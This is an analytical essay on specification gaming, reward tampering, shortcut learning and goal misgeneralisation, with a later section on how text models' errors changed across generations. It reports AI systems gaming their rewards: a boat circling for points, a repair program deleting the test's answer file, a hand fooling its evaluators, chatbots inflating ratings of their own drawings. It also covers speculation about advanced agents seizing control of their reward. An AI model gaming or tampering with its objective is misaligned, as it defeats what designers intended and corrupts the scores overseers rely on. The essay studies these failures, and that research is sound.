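The blinking platforms are an awkward example because Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why they blinked, so nobody could say exactly which part of the program had gone wrong. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz, also give a different account of the baited enemy, in which a known bug prevents the game from counting the agent's jump as a lost life. If that is right, the baiting also depended on faulty code, which moves it closer to tampering even though the agent's behaviour is exactly the same. In neither case did the agent take control of the place where the computer stored its score. Krakovna acknowledged that she had no real example of that, probably because the agents of the time had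 too few actions available to them.

Outside a game, the score has to exist somewhere too. Krakovna and colleagues observe that it may be a number in a computer or a set of preferences in somebody's head, and that an agent acting in the world could alter either. They imagine a system that directs traffic and is rewarded for satisfying drivers. It could give good directions, but it could also nudge drivers to prefer destinations that are easier to reach.

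### Ingenuity and misspecification

Whether any of this counts as failure depends on what the researcher is trying to build. Krakovna and colleagues describe two perspectives. Someone developing learning algorithms uses Atari games to test whether an algorithm can solve hard problems, so an exploit is a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to reach the objective it was given. Chrabaszcz and colleagues took this view when they listed the discovery of the *Q\*bert* bug among their paper's contributions, as evidence that a very basic algorithm from the 1970s could find novel solutions.

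Alignment researchers see the same ingenuity as the problem, because someone who wants a stack of Lego bricks has no use for a novel way of turning one upside down. Krakovna and colleagues blame the way people specified the task, "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm" (RL is reinforcement learning), whereas Shane's first principle blames the machine's lack of intelligence. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test problems, gives some support to Krakovna and colleagues' view. It reports that two learning algorithms, after some tuning, became quite good at increasing the reward they could see, but failed the problems in which that reward captured only part of what the designers wanted. The failure was unsurprising, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with such problems.

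Krakovna and colleagues want to keep the ingenuity. They credit it with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol and which astonished human experts. But they admit that they have no objective way to tell good unexpected solutions, like that move, from bad ones, like flipping the brick. Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules define winning. The proxy and the true reward are the same, so a program that gets better at one also gets better at the other.

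Where the two rewards differ, greater skill can make things worse. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and settle for one closer to what the designer wanted. In the invented boat race, suppose an agent can race well but times its turns badly, so that each circuit of the lagoon takes ten seconds instead of five. It could make only ten circuits, worth 300 points, while racing is worth 500, so it races. If it then learns to turn in time with the targets, circling becomes worth 600, and it gives up the race. Its proxy reward rises by 100 points, but it no longer finishes the race, which it used to win.

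In the notation above, a stronger optimiser can reach more of *S*. The highest *P* it can reach will rise or stay the same, but *T* can rise or fall. The Lego task shows how *T* could rise. If the flawed reward gave the same amounts as the final one, flipping the brick scored 0.25 and stacking it scored 1, so an agent skilled enough to stack would have had no reason to keep flipping. The outcome depends on whether the designer would welcome the highest-scoring behaviour of all, which was true of the Lego task if those figures apply, but not of CoastRunners.

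The *Q\*bert* results are a small real example of the harmful direction. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three agents with their algorithm and tested each at two stages. After about a fifth of the training, the agents' average scores were 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850. By the end, two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100, while the third averaged 263,242. The paper says the network that had found the blinking platforms failed to trigger them in 22 of 30 test games. The other eight games, at nearly a million points each, would produce roughly the third agent's average. So the exploit seems to have appeared only with longer training, although this is a single agent, and more training is not quite the same as a better algorithm. Researchers have since measured directly whether exploits grow with capability.

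### Closing the loophole

Anyone who hears these stories will probably think of a fix. Sims gave his creatures time to fall over before he began to measure their speed. OpenAI added white lines to help its human evaluators judge depth. Perhaps the cases are largely unrelated, and each shows only that somebody wrote a careless objective and had to write a better one.

Amodei and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede much of it. They say such problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or people could correct them without much harm. Rudner and Toner agree that the simplest problems, such as a robot exploiting a bug in a simulator, usually become obvious long before anyone deploys the system.

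Peter Krcah's jumping creatures show how a repair to the scoring can go wrong. Most of the creatures in his first experiments really jumped. They stood about 15 centimetres tall and got about seven centimetres off the ground. A few were motionless towers, rewarded for the height of their centre of gravity. Krcah eliminated these by scoring the height of the lowest block instead, since theirs never left the ground. But some creatures then improved their jumps nearly tenfold, and Krcah discovered the trick with the pole only when he watched them. The new score still rewarded tall creatures, because a longer pole can swing its foot higher.

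The numbers alone would have told him that the repair was a triumph.

Lehman and colleagues report several other attempts at repair, with mixed results. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stopped copying themselves there. When he changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

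William Punch helped physicists search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration. In automated program repair, however, researchers eventually got properly debugged programs every time by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

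So closing the loophole often works, though it may take several attempts. But in all these cases someone had to notice the exploit first, and that took little more than computer time. Rudner and Toner are more concerned about objectives whose faults do not show up in tests. Like Shane, they cite social media companies' recommendation systems. Such faults may become apparent only over a long time or at large scale, after they have already harmed people.

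Amodei and colleagues answer the charge of carelessness by pointing to causes that many tasks share. A robot can measure its success only through imperfect sensors. A reward based on an abstract idea may depend on a neural network that has learned the idea imperfectly. Some measures reinforce themselves. If a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, more people click on them, and a small early lead can become permanent. Careful designers face these difficulties too, and fixing one cause might prevent many different exploits.

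Krakovna found that people who hear one example often reply that you can just close the loophole. Any single loophole can seem obvious in hindsight, but 50 of them, roughly the length of her list at the time, seem much less obvious and make it easier to see that fixing them one by one does not scale.

The point is fair where it concerns foresight. Suppose a complicated task has 50 possible loopholes, and its designer has a 95% chance of anticipating each one. If the chances are independent, the designer will catch all 50 only about 8% of the time, or about 61% of the time if the chance for each is 99%. But the loopholes on Krakovna's list come from dozens of separate experiments, and no designer had to anticipate them all. The list shows that capable people keep failing to foresee exploits. It does not show how many exploits any one task contains, and the way it was compiled limits what anyone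 can infer from its length.

### What was still a forecast in 2020

The claim that the problem would grow with capability had much less support than the claim that it existed. Amodei and colleagues said they believed reward hacking was likely to become more common as agents and environments became more complex. They drew an analogy to software, in which longer programs contain more bugs. Similarly, an agent with more possible strategies should have more chances of finding one that breaks its reward. Four years later, Krakovna and colleagues still wrote that the problems were "likely to become more challenging". The collected examples could not settle the matter because they came from different programs doing different tasks, so they did not form a trend.

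The forecast also depended on how well people would learn to state their objectives. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that researchers' ability to specify tasks had to keep up with agents' ability to find unexpected solutions. Nobody knew in 2020 which would improve faster, and better AI might help with both. Clark and Amodei had already suggested in 2016 that a system trained on many games could learn a "common sense" reward function, which would make finishing the race the goal of a racing game. They recognized that an agent trained on games in which driving off the road carries a small penalty might wrongly assume the same where the stakes were higher.

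Krakovna and colleagues accepted that exploits of simulator bugs might seem irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator. They replied that the underlying fault was a false assumption by the designer, and that real tasks involve plenty of those. They gave the example of a traffic system whose designers might assume that the road network's software had no security holes. The argument is reasonable, but the traffic system was hypothetical. Everitt and colleagues discussed social media as a real system that might already have been tampering with its reward, but they presented the idea that its algorithms influence users' emotions to obtain more "likes" as a hypothesis.

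Serious tampering was the least like anything researchers had observed. Krakovna and colleagues imagined a very advanced system taking over the computer it ran on and setting its own reward to a high value. In a 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents mostly lacked the capability for this, but that they expected such problems to become more common as capability increased. They expected this partly because, by their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would increase the reward it observes. Taking control of the reward would increase it, so an agent would have that goal once it had the ability.

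That reasoning applies to an agent that chooses actions to maximise the reward it will observe. A trained network may not be such an agent. Training strengthens behaviour that has already earned reward, so a network that has never come across a way to tamper with its reward has had no chance to learn to do it.

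## Whether each example shows a lack of skill or a badly stated objective

Shane blames the machine, while Krakovna and colleagues blame the way the task was specified. Both can be right about the tower that fell over, because "smart" can mean either understanding what a person wants or searching well for whatever scores highest. People who have one of these abilities usually have the other. An accountant who finds a loophole in the tax code, for example, generally knows what the code was for. Machine learning can produce skill at searching without that understanding. Sims's program had no representation of walking or of what Sims hoped to see, yet it found a way of covering ground he had not thought of.

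So "not smart enough" is plainly true of the tower if it refers to understanding. It is much harder to defend if it refers to search, since the program found a high score, which was all it was looking for. Three questions help to sort the other examples:

1. Did the system score well on its stated objective?
2. Would a better learner with the same objective and data stop doing it?
3. Would a corrected objective or better data stop it?

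The recipes from Shane's early network show a clear capability failure, in which a system does badly even by its own objective because it lacks skill, data or size. On Science Friday she described recipes that had cookies in the title but were making soup by the end, because text-generating programs lose track of what they are writing. Real recipes don't change dishes halfway through, so these mistakes also lower the network's score at predicting text. A network with a longer memory would score better and make fewer such mistakes without anyone restating the task.

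The answers for the tower are the opposite. It scored well, a better search would only have found better ways of falling, and Sims stopped the falling by changing what he measured. Many cases are harder to classify, mostly because the question about a better learner concerns a system that nobody has built.

### The sheep detector that learned grass

Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018) is a reprint of the blog post in which Shane first told the sheep story. She gave landscape photographs to Microsoft Azure's image-labelling service, which tagged sheep in empty green fields. In one case she found none even after zooming in and inspecting every speck. Real sheep were labelled as cats when they were indoors, as dogs when somebody held them, and as flowers when they had been painted orange. Shane collected more such mistakes in a Twitter thread, mostly using another program,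 NeuralTalk2.

The story changed as she and others retold it. A month later, on AI Weirdness, it was about an algorithm that was "supposed to recognize sheep" but had learned to recognise grass. The introduction to the Science Friday interview describes somebody training a network to recognise sheep. The Azure service was in fact built as a general-purpose labeller, not a sheep detector. This matters because a sheep detector that responds to grass is bad at its only job, while a general labeller can be wrong about empty hillsides and still score well on average.

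It probably did have a good average. Shane wrote that image recognition works well "if life plays by the rules", though she did not measure this. She also had no access to the training photographs, so she could only infer that the network had seen many sheep on grass and confused the two. She is probably right, given how the labels changed with the surroundings.

Whether a better learner would stop making this mistake depends on those photographs. Suppose the training set has 1,000 pictures of green hills, and 990 of them contain sheep. A network that labels every green hill "sheep" is right 99% of the time, and a better learner could get the other ten right by picking out the animals. If all 1,000 pictures contain sheep, labeling every green hill "sheep" is always right, so a better learner can't improve the score. To learn the difference between sheep and grass, the network then needs pictures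 of empty hills, or of sheep in other places, such as kitchens.

This is shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that happens to go with the right answer in the training data. Shane fairly complains that the network had not learned that "sheep" means the animal. But the remedy may be more varied photographs, and a more intelligent network might do no better without them.

### The ruler in the skin pictures

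The story of the skin-cancer algorithm that detected rulers probably goes back to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a reply to two letters about the possible pitfalls of such classifiers. According to the passage people usually quote, the algorithm seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because the training pictures with rulers were more often of malignant lesions. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so malignant ones are more likely to be photographed with a ruler. The quoted claim is milder than retellings such as the introduction on Science Friday, in which tumours always have a ruler next to them.

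A network can use both the ruler and the skin. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes what individual units in a skin-lesion network responded to. Some units matched signs that dermatologists look for, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. One responded to the measurement scale bar, and the network used it slightly more for melanoma. Others responded to blue plasters and to red skin, which the network treated as strong evidence for the category "other".

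*CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairer skin diagnosis, describes a starker result from Bissoto and colleagues. Classifiers trained on two collections of skin pictures stayed accurate when the lesion was missing from the picture. They must have relied on other cues, which may include rulers, ink marks, hair and the borders of the frame. This is better evidence than a heat map, which highlights the parts of a picture a network seems to rely on. *CAMEO* notes that its own heat-map method responds strongly to any sharp edge, so a ruler could be highlighted even if the classifier hardly used it.

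These classifiers did very well by their own objective. *What is AI?*, a review of AI in dermatology, says that the algorithms outperformed dermatologists in all the published studies, but that researchers had generally trained and tested each network on the same dataset. One network, trained on nearly 20,000 pictures, correctly diagnosed only 29 of 100 lesions when other researchers tested it on pictures from a different collection. Rulers may not have caused the low score, since the two collections could have differed in many ways.

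A better learner would probably still use the ruler. Suppose, hypothetically, that a lesion looks equally likely to be benign or malignant, and that rulers appear in 60% of malignant pictures and 20% of benign ones. A ruler then raises the chance of malignancy to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, and its absence lowers the chance to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%. A learner that ignored the ruler would score worse on pictures taken in the same way, unless the skin alone settled the diagnosis. But in a clinic where staff photograph every mole next to a ruler, the ruler would still raise the learner's estimate even though it no longer helps distinguish malignant moles from benign ones.

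Better data can make a shortcut useless. *Ultrasound image analysis using deep neural networks* describes a network that distinguishes benign from malignant ovarian tumours. About 80% of both the benign and the malignant images contained calipers, the marks an operator places on a scan to measure something, much like a ruler in a photograph. The network caught 88.8% of malignant tumours in images with calipers and 89.6% in images without them. It correctly cleared 79.1% and 82.4% of the benign ones, and statistical tests found no significant difference in its outputs. Nobody had to teach the network that calipers are not part of the body, because they carried no information about the diagnosis and relying on them would not have improved its results.

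### The deleted answers

Westley Weimer, one of the researchers behind the automated repair program GenProg, gave an early account of the deleted answer files in his keynote talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). GenProg makes random edits to a faulty program and keeps the versions that pass the most tests. According to Weimer's slides, the tests compared the program's output with a file of trusted output, and GenProg's "fix" was to delete that file and output nothing.

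Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for the story. The paper doesn't mention the deletion, but it shows how one could happen without the plan that Shane's wording suggests. The method treats a program as a list of assembly instructions, the small steps that a processor carries out. It copies an instruction to another place, deletes one, swaps two, or joins parts of two versions, but never writes a new instruction. It makes these edits without safety checks. Some versions corrupted their own memory and others ignored the usual signals to stop, so the researchers ran them all inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one. If someone runs enough programs scrambled this way, it isn't surprising that one eventually deletes a file.

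The program got a perfect score, so a better learner would have had no reason to avoid the deletion. But the deletion hardly shows skill at searching either, because by Lehman and colleagues' account competing programs also got perfect scores, so selection could not favour it. The case counts as reward tampering because the program interfered with how its score was computed, though it did so by luck. To prevent it, the researchers could keep the trusted file out of the program's reach or count a missing file as a failure.

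Weimer's talk included cases where the tests were at fault. A web server called nullhttpd had a bug that let attackers break in through POST, the command a browser uses to send data to a site. The researchers gave GenProg five tests of ordinary behaviour, none of which used POST, and it repaired the bug by removing POST. Weimer compared GenProg to a child who has been told to get into the bathtub and complains that "you didn't say I had to wash". After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

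He also condensed the lesson into a formula:

repair quality = min(technique, test suite)

Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1, with the technique at 0.9 and the tests at 0.4. The repair's quality is 0.4. Improving the technique to 0.99 changes nothing, whereas improving the tests to 0.8 doubles the quality. If the technique is instead at 0.3, improving the tests doesn't help, and GenProg needs more skill. Shane's diagnosis fits this last case, and the alignment researchers' fits the others.

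But the formula leaves out the alignment researchers' more worrying claim that a better technique can do damage. Under the formula, the worst it can do is fail to help. In the invented boat race, an agent that got better at turning stopped finishing the race. The nullhttpd repair could be a mild case of the same thing, since a tool too weak to find it would have left POST working, although it would also have left the security hole.

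In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Weimer and his co-authors point out that tests are always partial, so someone can always write a program that passes them but doesn't do what people wanted. They also found that an unintended repair can be harmless. GenProg once stopped an attack on OpenLDAP, a directory server, by removing a faulty loop, and removing it limited the range of request tags to 127. A developer would have fixed the loop differently, but the software defines only 30 tags, so the two repairs behave identically in practice.

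### The tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin that ended with a competition. The students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Lehman and colleagues, including Miikkulainen, report that most students wrote conventional programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was an evolved neural network that took in the board and gave the coordinates of its next move.

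Its outputs used an exponential function, which let it name squares very far away. The other programs enlarged their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. Evolution favoured networks that named distant squares immediately, because they won a lot of games.

A rough calculation shows how easily a network could produce this by chance. With an exponential function, an internal signal of 3 puts the move about 20 squares away (*e*³), and a signal of 10 puts it about 22,000 squares away (*e*¹⁰). If the opponent stores every square of a board 22,000 squares wide and high, it needs room for nearly 500 million squares. At one byte each, that is about 500 megabytes, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997. A few larger connection weights would be enough to raise the signal that far, so the network did not need any information about memory.

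So it scored well without understanding what it was doing to the other programs. A better player would have little reason to give up the trick, because crashing the opponent won the game at once, and good play could do no better. Skill would matter only against programs that didn't crash, because placing a piece thousands of squares away would then waste a turn. A very capable learner might play properly against those programs and crash the others. The organisers could stop the trick by limiting the coordinates, or by replaying any game that ended in a crash.

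Rudner and Toner list the case as specification gaming, which is right if the purpose was to play tic-tac-toe well. If the student only wanted to win the competition, the program did what the student wanted, because the rules counted a crash as a forfeit. Any lack of skill was in the opponents' programs, which crashed. The case is not tampering, because the competition recorded the results correctly.

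### The other examples

The same questions sort most of the remaining examples, including the tench and Amazon's résumé sorter from Shane's TED talk. The last column gives the reason wherever the label is doubtful.

| Example | Kind of failure | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tower that falls instead of walking | specification gaming | |
| "Jumper" that flips a long pole | specification gaming | |
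| Twitching for free energy | specification gaming | |
| Vibrating against the floor | specification gaming | |
| Clapping body parts together to fly | specification gaming | |
| Empty list that counts as sorted | specification gaming | |
| Robot that grows very long legs | specification gaming | |
| Boat that circles for points | specification gaming | |
| *Doom* player whose enemies never fire | specification gaming | the trick worked only in a learned imitation of the game, and a better imitation might have ruled it out |
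| Digital organisms that "play dead" | specification gaming | the organisms had no stated objective, only a test to survive |
| Aircraft landing with an overflowing force | reward tampering | the overflow corrupted a number used for the score, but it happened in the simulated physics |
| *Q\*bert* blinking platforms | reward tampering | nobody knew which part of the game had gone wrong |
| Tench detector that responds to fingers | shortcut learning | |
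| Amazon's résumé sorter | capability failure | it also picked up misleading cues from past résumés |
| Unfortunate paint colours | capability failure | the score also ignored what a customer would think of the name |

Rudner and Toner classify the résumé sorter differently, as a possible case of misspecification, because Amazon wanted strong candidates but had built a tool that favoured people similar to those it had already hired. This explains the bias against women but not the nearly random recommendations that Dastin's sources described, since a tool that copied past hiring well would at least have recommended people who resembled Amazon's employees.

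All the examples that Shane shares with Lehman and colleagues are gaming or tampering, because the system did well on its stated objective. Her first principle therefore fits the examples she collected elsewhere better than it fits the tower and the other shared examples.

The labels also overlap. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers shuffled the answers every generation so that evolution could not build them in. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could get everything right by eating every other object. Randomizing the order fixed the problem. The networks' reliance on an accidental pattern is shortcut learning, but it also meets the definition of specification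 gaming.

### Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralisation

Later researchers distinguished some of the failures that the anecdotes had grouped together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. One example is a program that describes a green hillside as grazing sheep.

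In a toy example, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were always in the other two. The network did well on new pictures of the same type, but when the researchers moved the shapes to different corners, they found that it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. A capability failure would have shown up in the ordinary test, whereas detecting a shortcut takes a second test in which the accidental cue no longer matches the right answer.

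Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied game-playing agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralisation means that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one intended, although its training reward was correct. In the video game CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

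CoinRun differs from the boat race, where circling earned more points than racing. Running past the coin earned nothing, so correcting the reward could not have fixed the problem. The problem came from the training levels, where getting the coin and going to the far end had always led to the same place. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it less often. In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests. They had trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, they kept collecting more than they could use.

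The sheep and coin failures have a similar cause. In training, the intended cue coincided with an accidental one. But the sheep labeller only produced a wrong caption, while the CoinRun agent competently did the wrong thing. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), a DeepMind team that included Krakovna, describe more cases in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In one, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and lost points.

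These results partly support both diagnoses. As Shane would expect, the agents had not learned what the task was about. But they could still run, jump and follow as well as before, and improving those skills would only have made them reach the wrong place faster.

### Whether understanding the request would be enough

Shane's reading is defensible even where the search was excellent, because she regards literal obedience as itself stupid. Nobody who understood what a race is would try to win one by pushing over a tower, so calling an objective badly stated may only describe how people have to cope with machines that can't understand them.

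Rob Bensinger had already answered a similar argument in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Some people thought that a superintelligent AI would be safe because it would be clever enough to know what its makers meant. Bensinger accepted that it would know, but argued that what an AI knows and what it acts on are separate parts of its design. Its makers have to give it the aim of doing what they mean, and they have to do so while it is still too weak to work out their meaning for them. If they give it some other aim, it will have no reason to correct their mistake once it becomes clever enough to see it.

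Sims's experiment can be adapted to show the difference. Suppose his program could perfectly predict whether he would approve of a creature, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tower averages three metres per second and gets an approval of 0, while a walking creature averages two metres per second and gets an approval of 1. The fitness function is

fitness = speed + *w* × approval

where *w* is the weight that Sims gives to his own predicted approval. If *w* is zero, as it was in effect, the tower wins by 3 to 2 however accurate the prediction is. If *w* is more than 1, the walker wins. The program understands Sims equally well in both cases, and only the objective has changed.

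But the example also shows that Shane's defence is partly right. Sims had to work out that the creatures were using their initial height, and then write a rule against it. With the prediction, he could have set one number and let the program deal with towers, somersaults and anything else he had not foreseen. Understanding makes a good objective much easier to state, but it does not remove the need to state one. Predicted approval is still a proxy, and human approval can be won without doing the task. The robot hand, for example, won its evaluators' approval by hovering in front of an object.

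Shane's defence is also stronger for machines that take requests in words. Sims gave his program a formula for average velocity, which needed no interpretation. A system told in English to win a race has to work out what the sentence means, so it may seem odd for it to understand every sentence except its own instructions. Bensinger's reply still applies, though less strongly, because whether the system acts on the meaning depends on its training. A system consistently rewarded for doing what people meant would tend to act on what it understood. But if training rewarded something that only usually coincided with what people meant, the system could understand them and still do something else when the two differed, as happened when the coin was not at the end of the level.

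None of the machines in the shared examples understood what its designer wanted, so the examples can't show whether Shane or Bensinger is right. The towers and the tic-tac-toe player would have behaved the same way whether or not understanding is enough to prevent such behavior. A test would need a system that can correctly describe what its designer wants and can also score higher by doing something else.

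## What happened to the comic mistakes as models improved

Some of the comic failures, such as misspelling words or losing track of a recipe halfway through, happened because the network was bad at its task, not because its objective was badly stated. If Shane was right that AI is dangerous because it is not smart enough, such failures should fade as AI gets smarter. Since 2016 she has more or less tested this by giving successive generations of text-generating networks much the same jobs, such as inventing pickup lines, Halloween costumes and things to draw, and posting the results on her blog.

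Shane's published examples give only a rough picture of how the mistakes changed over time. She changed her methods as the models grew, and she mostly published the outputs that amused her, so the examples are not a representative sample.

### Halloween costumes from 2017 to 2020

In 2017 Shane asked her readers for costume ideas and received more than 4,500. She used them to train char-rnn, a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a running summary of the text to help it predict the next letter (AI Weirdness, 2017). It started with no English and learned the most common words first, so an early sample included "Sexy Purbie Lampire". With more training it became surprisingly good at combining costumes, as in "Spartan Gandalf" and "Strawberry shark", but it still produced "Grankenstein" and "A masked scorby-babbersy". It also suggested "Statue of pizza", since it couldn't learn from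 a list of names why the Statue of Liberty makes a plausible costume and a statue of pizza doesn't.

Two years later Shane tried GPT-2, a larger network that OpenAI had pretrained on a great deal of internet text. She then trained it further on her list. She recalled on AI Weirdness (2020) that its costumes included "incognito llama" and "gothy giraffe". Even the less plausible ones, such as "pajamas made of wood and spiders", used real words.

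GPT-3, released in 2020, was 116 times bigger than GPT-2, according to Cambridge Language Sciences. It was too big for Shane to train on her list, so she gave it the opening of an article about the year's popular costumes to complete. It produced what she called a fairly boring imitation of online articles, with entries such as "Power Armor Costume 7". To get anything odd, she had to write an opening that could not have been in its training text, which ended in October 2019. She wrote that a virus had ruled out big parties and that people needed costumes visible from a long way off. GPT-3's suggestions included transforming into "an enormous roadside billboard".

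### Why the nonsense words went away

Char-rnn has to get every letter right. If it picks an acceptable next letter 97% of the time, a 20-letter costume name has a 0.97²⁰ chance, or about 54%, of containing no mistakes. At 99.9% per letter, the chance is 98%. A modest gain in predicting letters is therefore enough to turn a list full of gibberish into one with hardly any. Pretraining on internet text brings that gain because common words appear there many thousands of times, while most words in a list of a few thousand costumes appear only once or twice.

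GPT-2 and GPT-3 also have the advantage of predicting tokens, which are chunks of text that are often whole words or large parts of words. They can produce a common word in one piece, with no opportunity to misspell it.

Shane's return to char-rnn in 2025 helps to separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. She trained a bigger version on the 2017 costumes and wrote on AI Weirdness (2025) that she couldn't tell whether the extra size helped. One of its costumes was "Burderous bread cat". When she started a costume with "Kpop", to see if the network would produce the title of that year's hit *KPop Demon Hunters*, she got "Kpop Dead of Turtles". Her readers then sent in more ideas, which brought the list to 8,362 entries and included characters from the film and one mention of its title. After retraining, the network produced "Kpop dumpster". Shane explained in a follow-up post that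 without internet text it could not link the characters to one another, or even "Kpop" to "K-Pop".

The larger models can still produce gibberish if someone raises their temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common as it increases. At a temperature *T*, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For *Botober 2023*, one of her annual October lists of drawing prompts, Shane raised GPT-4's temperature from the default of 1.0 to 1.2. The model produced "SPOGGY NOODLE", and its answers would start strange and then turn into incoherent run-on sentences.

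A small rise in temperature can have a large effect because there are so many unlikely tokens. Suppose that at each step one sensible token has a probability of 99.9%, and 10,000 senseless ones share the remaining 0.1% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases the combined probability of the senseless tokens to about 1.4%. Over 100 tokens, the chance of getting at least one rises from about 10% to 77%, and everything after it continues from text that contains nonsense. GPT-4 could therefore still write like char-rnn, but its training had made such writing very improbable.

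### Pickup lines and drawing prompts

In 2017, a small network generated the line that became the title of Shane's book. Shane wrote in a post, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *This Artificial Neural Network Generates Absurd Pickup Lines*, that the network had learned basic forms such as "You must be a … because…". The Next Web printed another of its lines, which is built like a pun but doesn't contain one: "Are you a candle? Because you're so hot of the looks with you."

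In 2021 Shane gave GPT-3 the headline of an imaginary article about the year's top pickup lines. GPT-3 came in four sizes, from largest to smallest DaVinci, Curie, Babbage and Ada. Vice reported that DaVinci was by far the most intelligible, with lines such as "I don't care if you're a doggo in a trenchcoat". Curie came closest to what Shane called depressing online lists. The Next Web's selection of Ada's attempts read like a shop's stock list and included "2017 Rugboat 2-tone Neck Tie Shirt".

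She came closest to a controlled comparison in *Botober 2022* (2022), where she prompted all four model sizes for things to draw. Ada first produced "N sculpture" and "Standing oo", and it still produced "Inversepickleds" after she turned down its randomness. Babbage returned "a Garlic Plant with stingingwings" and Curie "SMALL RED DUCK BIG LABEL". DaVinci also invented words, but they had recognisable parts, such as "Golden forearmadillo". The themes and settings varied, so the comparison was not strictly controlled, but the output did become less garbled as the models got larger.

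| Model | Pickup line | Halloween costume | Thing to draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| char-rnn, 2017 | "You look like a thing and I love you" | "Grankenstein" | |
| GPT-2, 2019 | | "gothy giraffe" | "Take Control of Ostrich" |
| GPT-3, 2020–2022 | "You have a lovely face. Can I put it on an air freshener?" | "Power Armor Costume 7" | "Goats that are also computers but also goats" |
| GPT-4, 2023 | | | "Thimble-sized Thunderstorm" |

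The complaint soon changed from garbled text to bland text. In 2022 Shane had to switch from a newer version of DaVinci to the original because the newer one followed the conversation well but wrote too bland a list. In 2023 she found that the leading chatbots all tended towards spooky graveyards and beach sunsets. GPT-4 kept using alliteration, and when she asked it to stop, it agreed but then used more. For October 2026 she tried Google's Gemma 3 and gave up when it suggested "The Autumnal Autumning" twice in one list. She went back to char-rnn and trained it on 42,000 racehorse names (AI Weirdness, 2026).

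Some of this is a matter of taste. A company selling an assistant has good reason to prefer a sunset to a spoggy noodle, and Shane's taste is unusual among customers. But better models did fix the spelling and grammar mistakes.

### The giraffe with no spots

Pictures were harder for the models. A plain brown giraffe with no spots was born at a Tennessee zoo on 31 July 2023, probably the first anywhere since 1972. Shane realised that image-recognition systems were unlikely to have been trained on pictures of one, and in *AI vs a giraffe with no spots* she tested two recent models, MMICL and InstructBLIP, on photographs of it.

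MMICL's answers never mentioned the missing spots, and its answer to her question about the giraffe's colour included "tan with brown spots". InstructBLIP's description was more fluent but added two chairs, a person in a grey shirt and a pink umbrella. When she asked whether anything was unusual about the animal's coat, one answer was that solid brown was a rare colour, which is nearly right. Other answers were that the giraffe seemed to be spotted or striped, or that it was wearing a coat.

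Shane then asked InstructBLIP whether the giraffe was "striped, spotted, or plain", and it answered that the giraffe was striped. When Shane put "spotted" or "plain" first, it answered that the giraffe was spotted.

She suggested three reasons for the failure: AI does best on images it has seen before, it tends to "sand away the unusual" by giving the most likely answer, and she was looking for its worst work while its makers advertised its best. She called the experiment brief and "entirely unscientific", but she did run a useful check by repeating the questions with a normally patterned baby giraffe. She got the same range of answers, including "striped". Her first reason can't explain that, because pictures of ordinary giraffes are plentiful. The model seems to have answered largely from the wording of the question and from what people usually write about giraffes. That is worse than failing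 to recognise a rare animal, and adding photographs of spotless giraffes to the training data would not have been enough to fix it.

### Chatbots that rated their own drawings

In *ASCII art by chatbot*, from the same year, Shane asked chatbots to draw pictures out of keyboard characters and then rate them. ChatGPT drew a running unicorn that looked to her like an elongated chickpea and gave it nine out of ten. Bard, Google's chatbot, gave its unicorn ten. She never saw a rating below seven. Asking for changes raised the ratings, except that a drawing already rated ten dropped to nine and a half.

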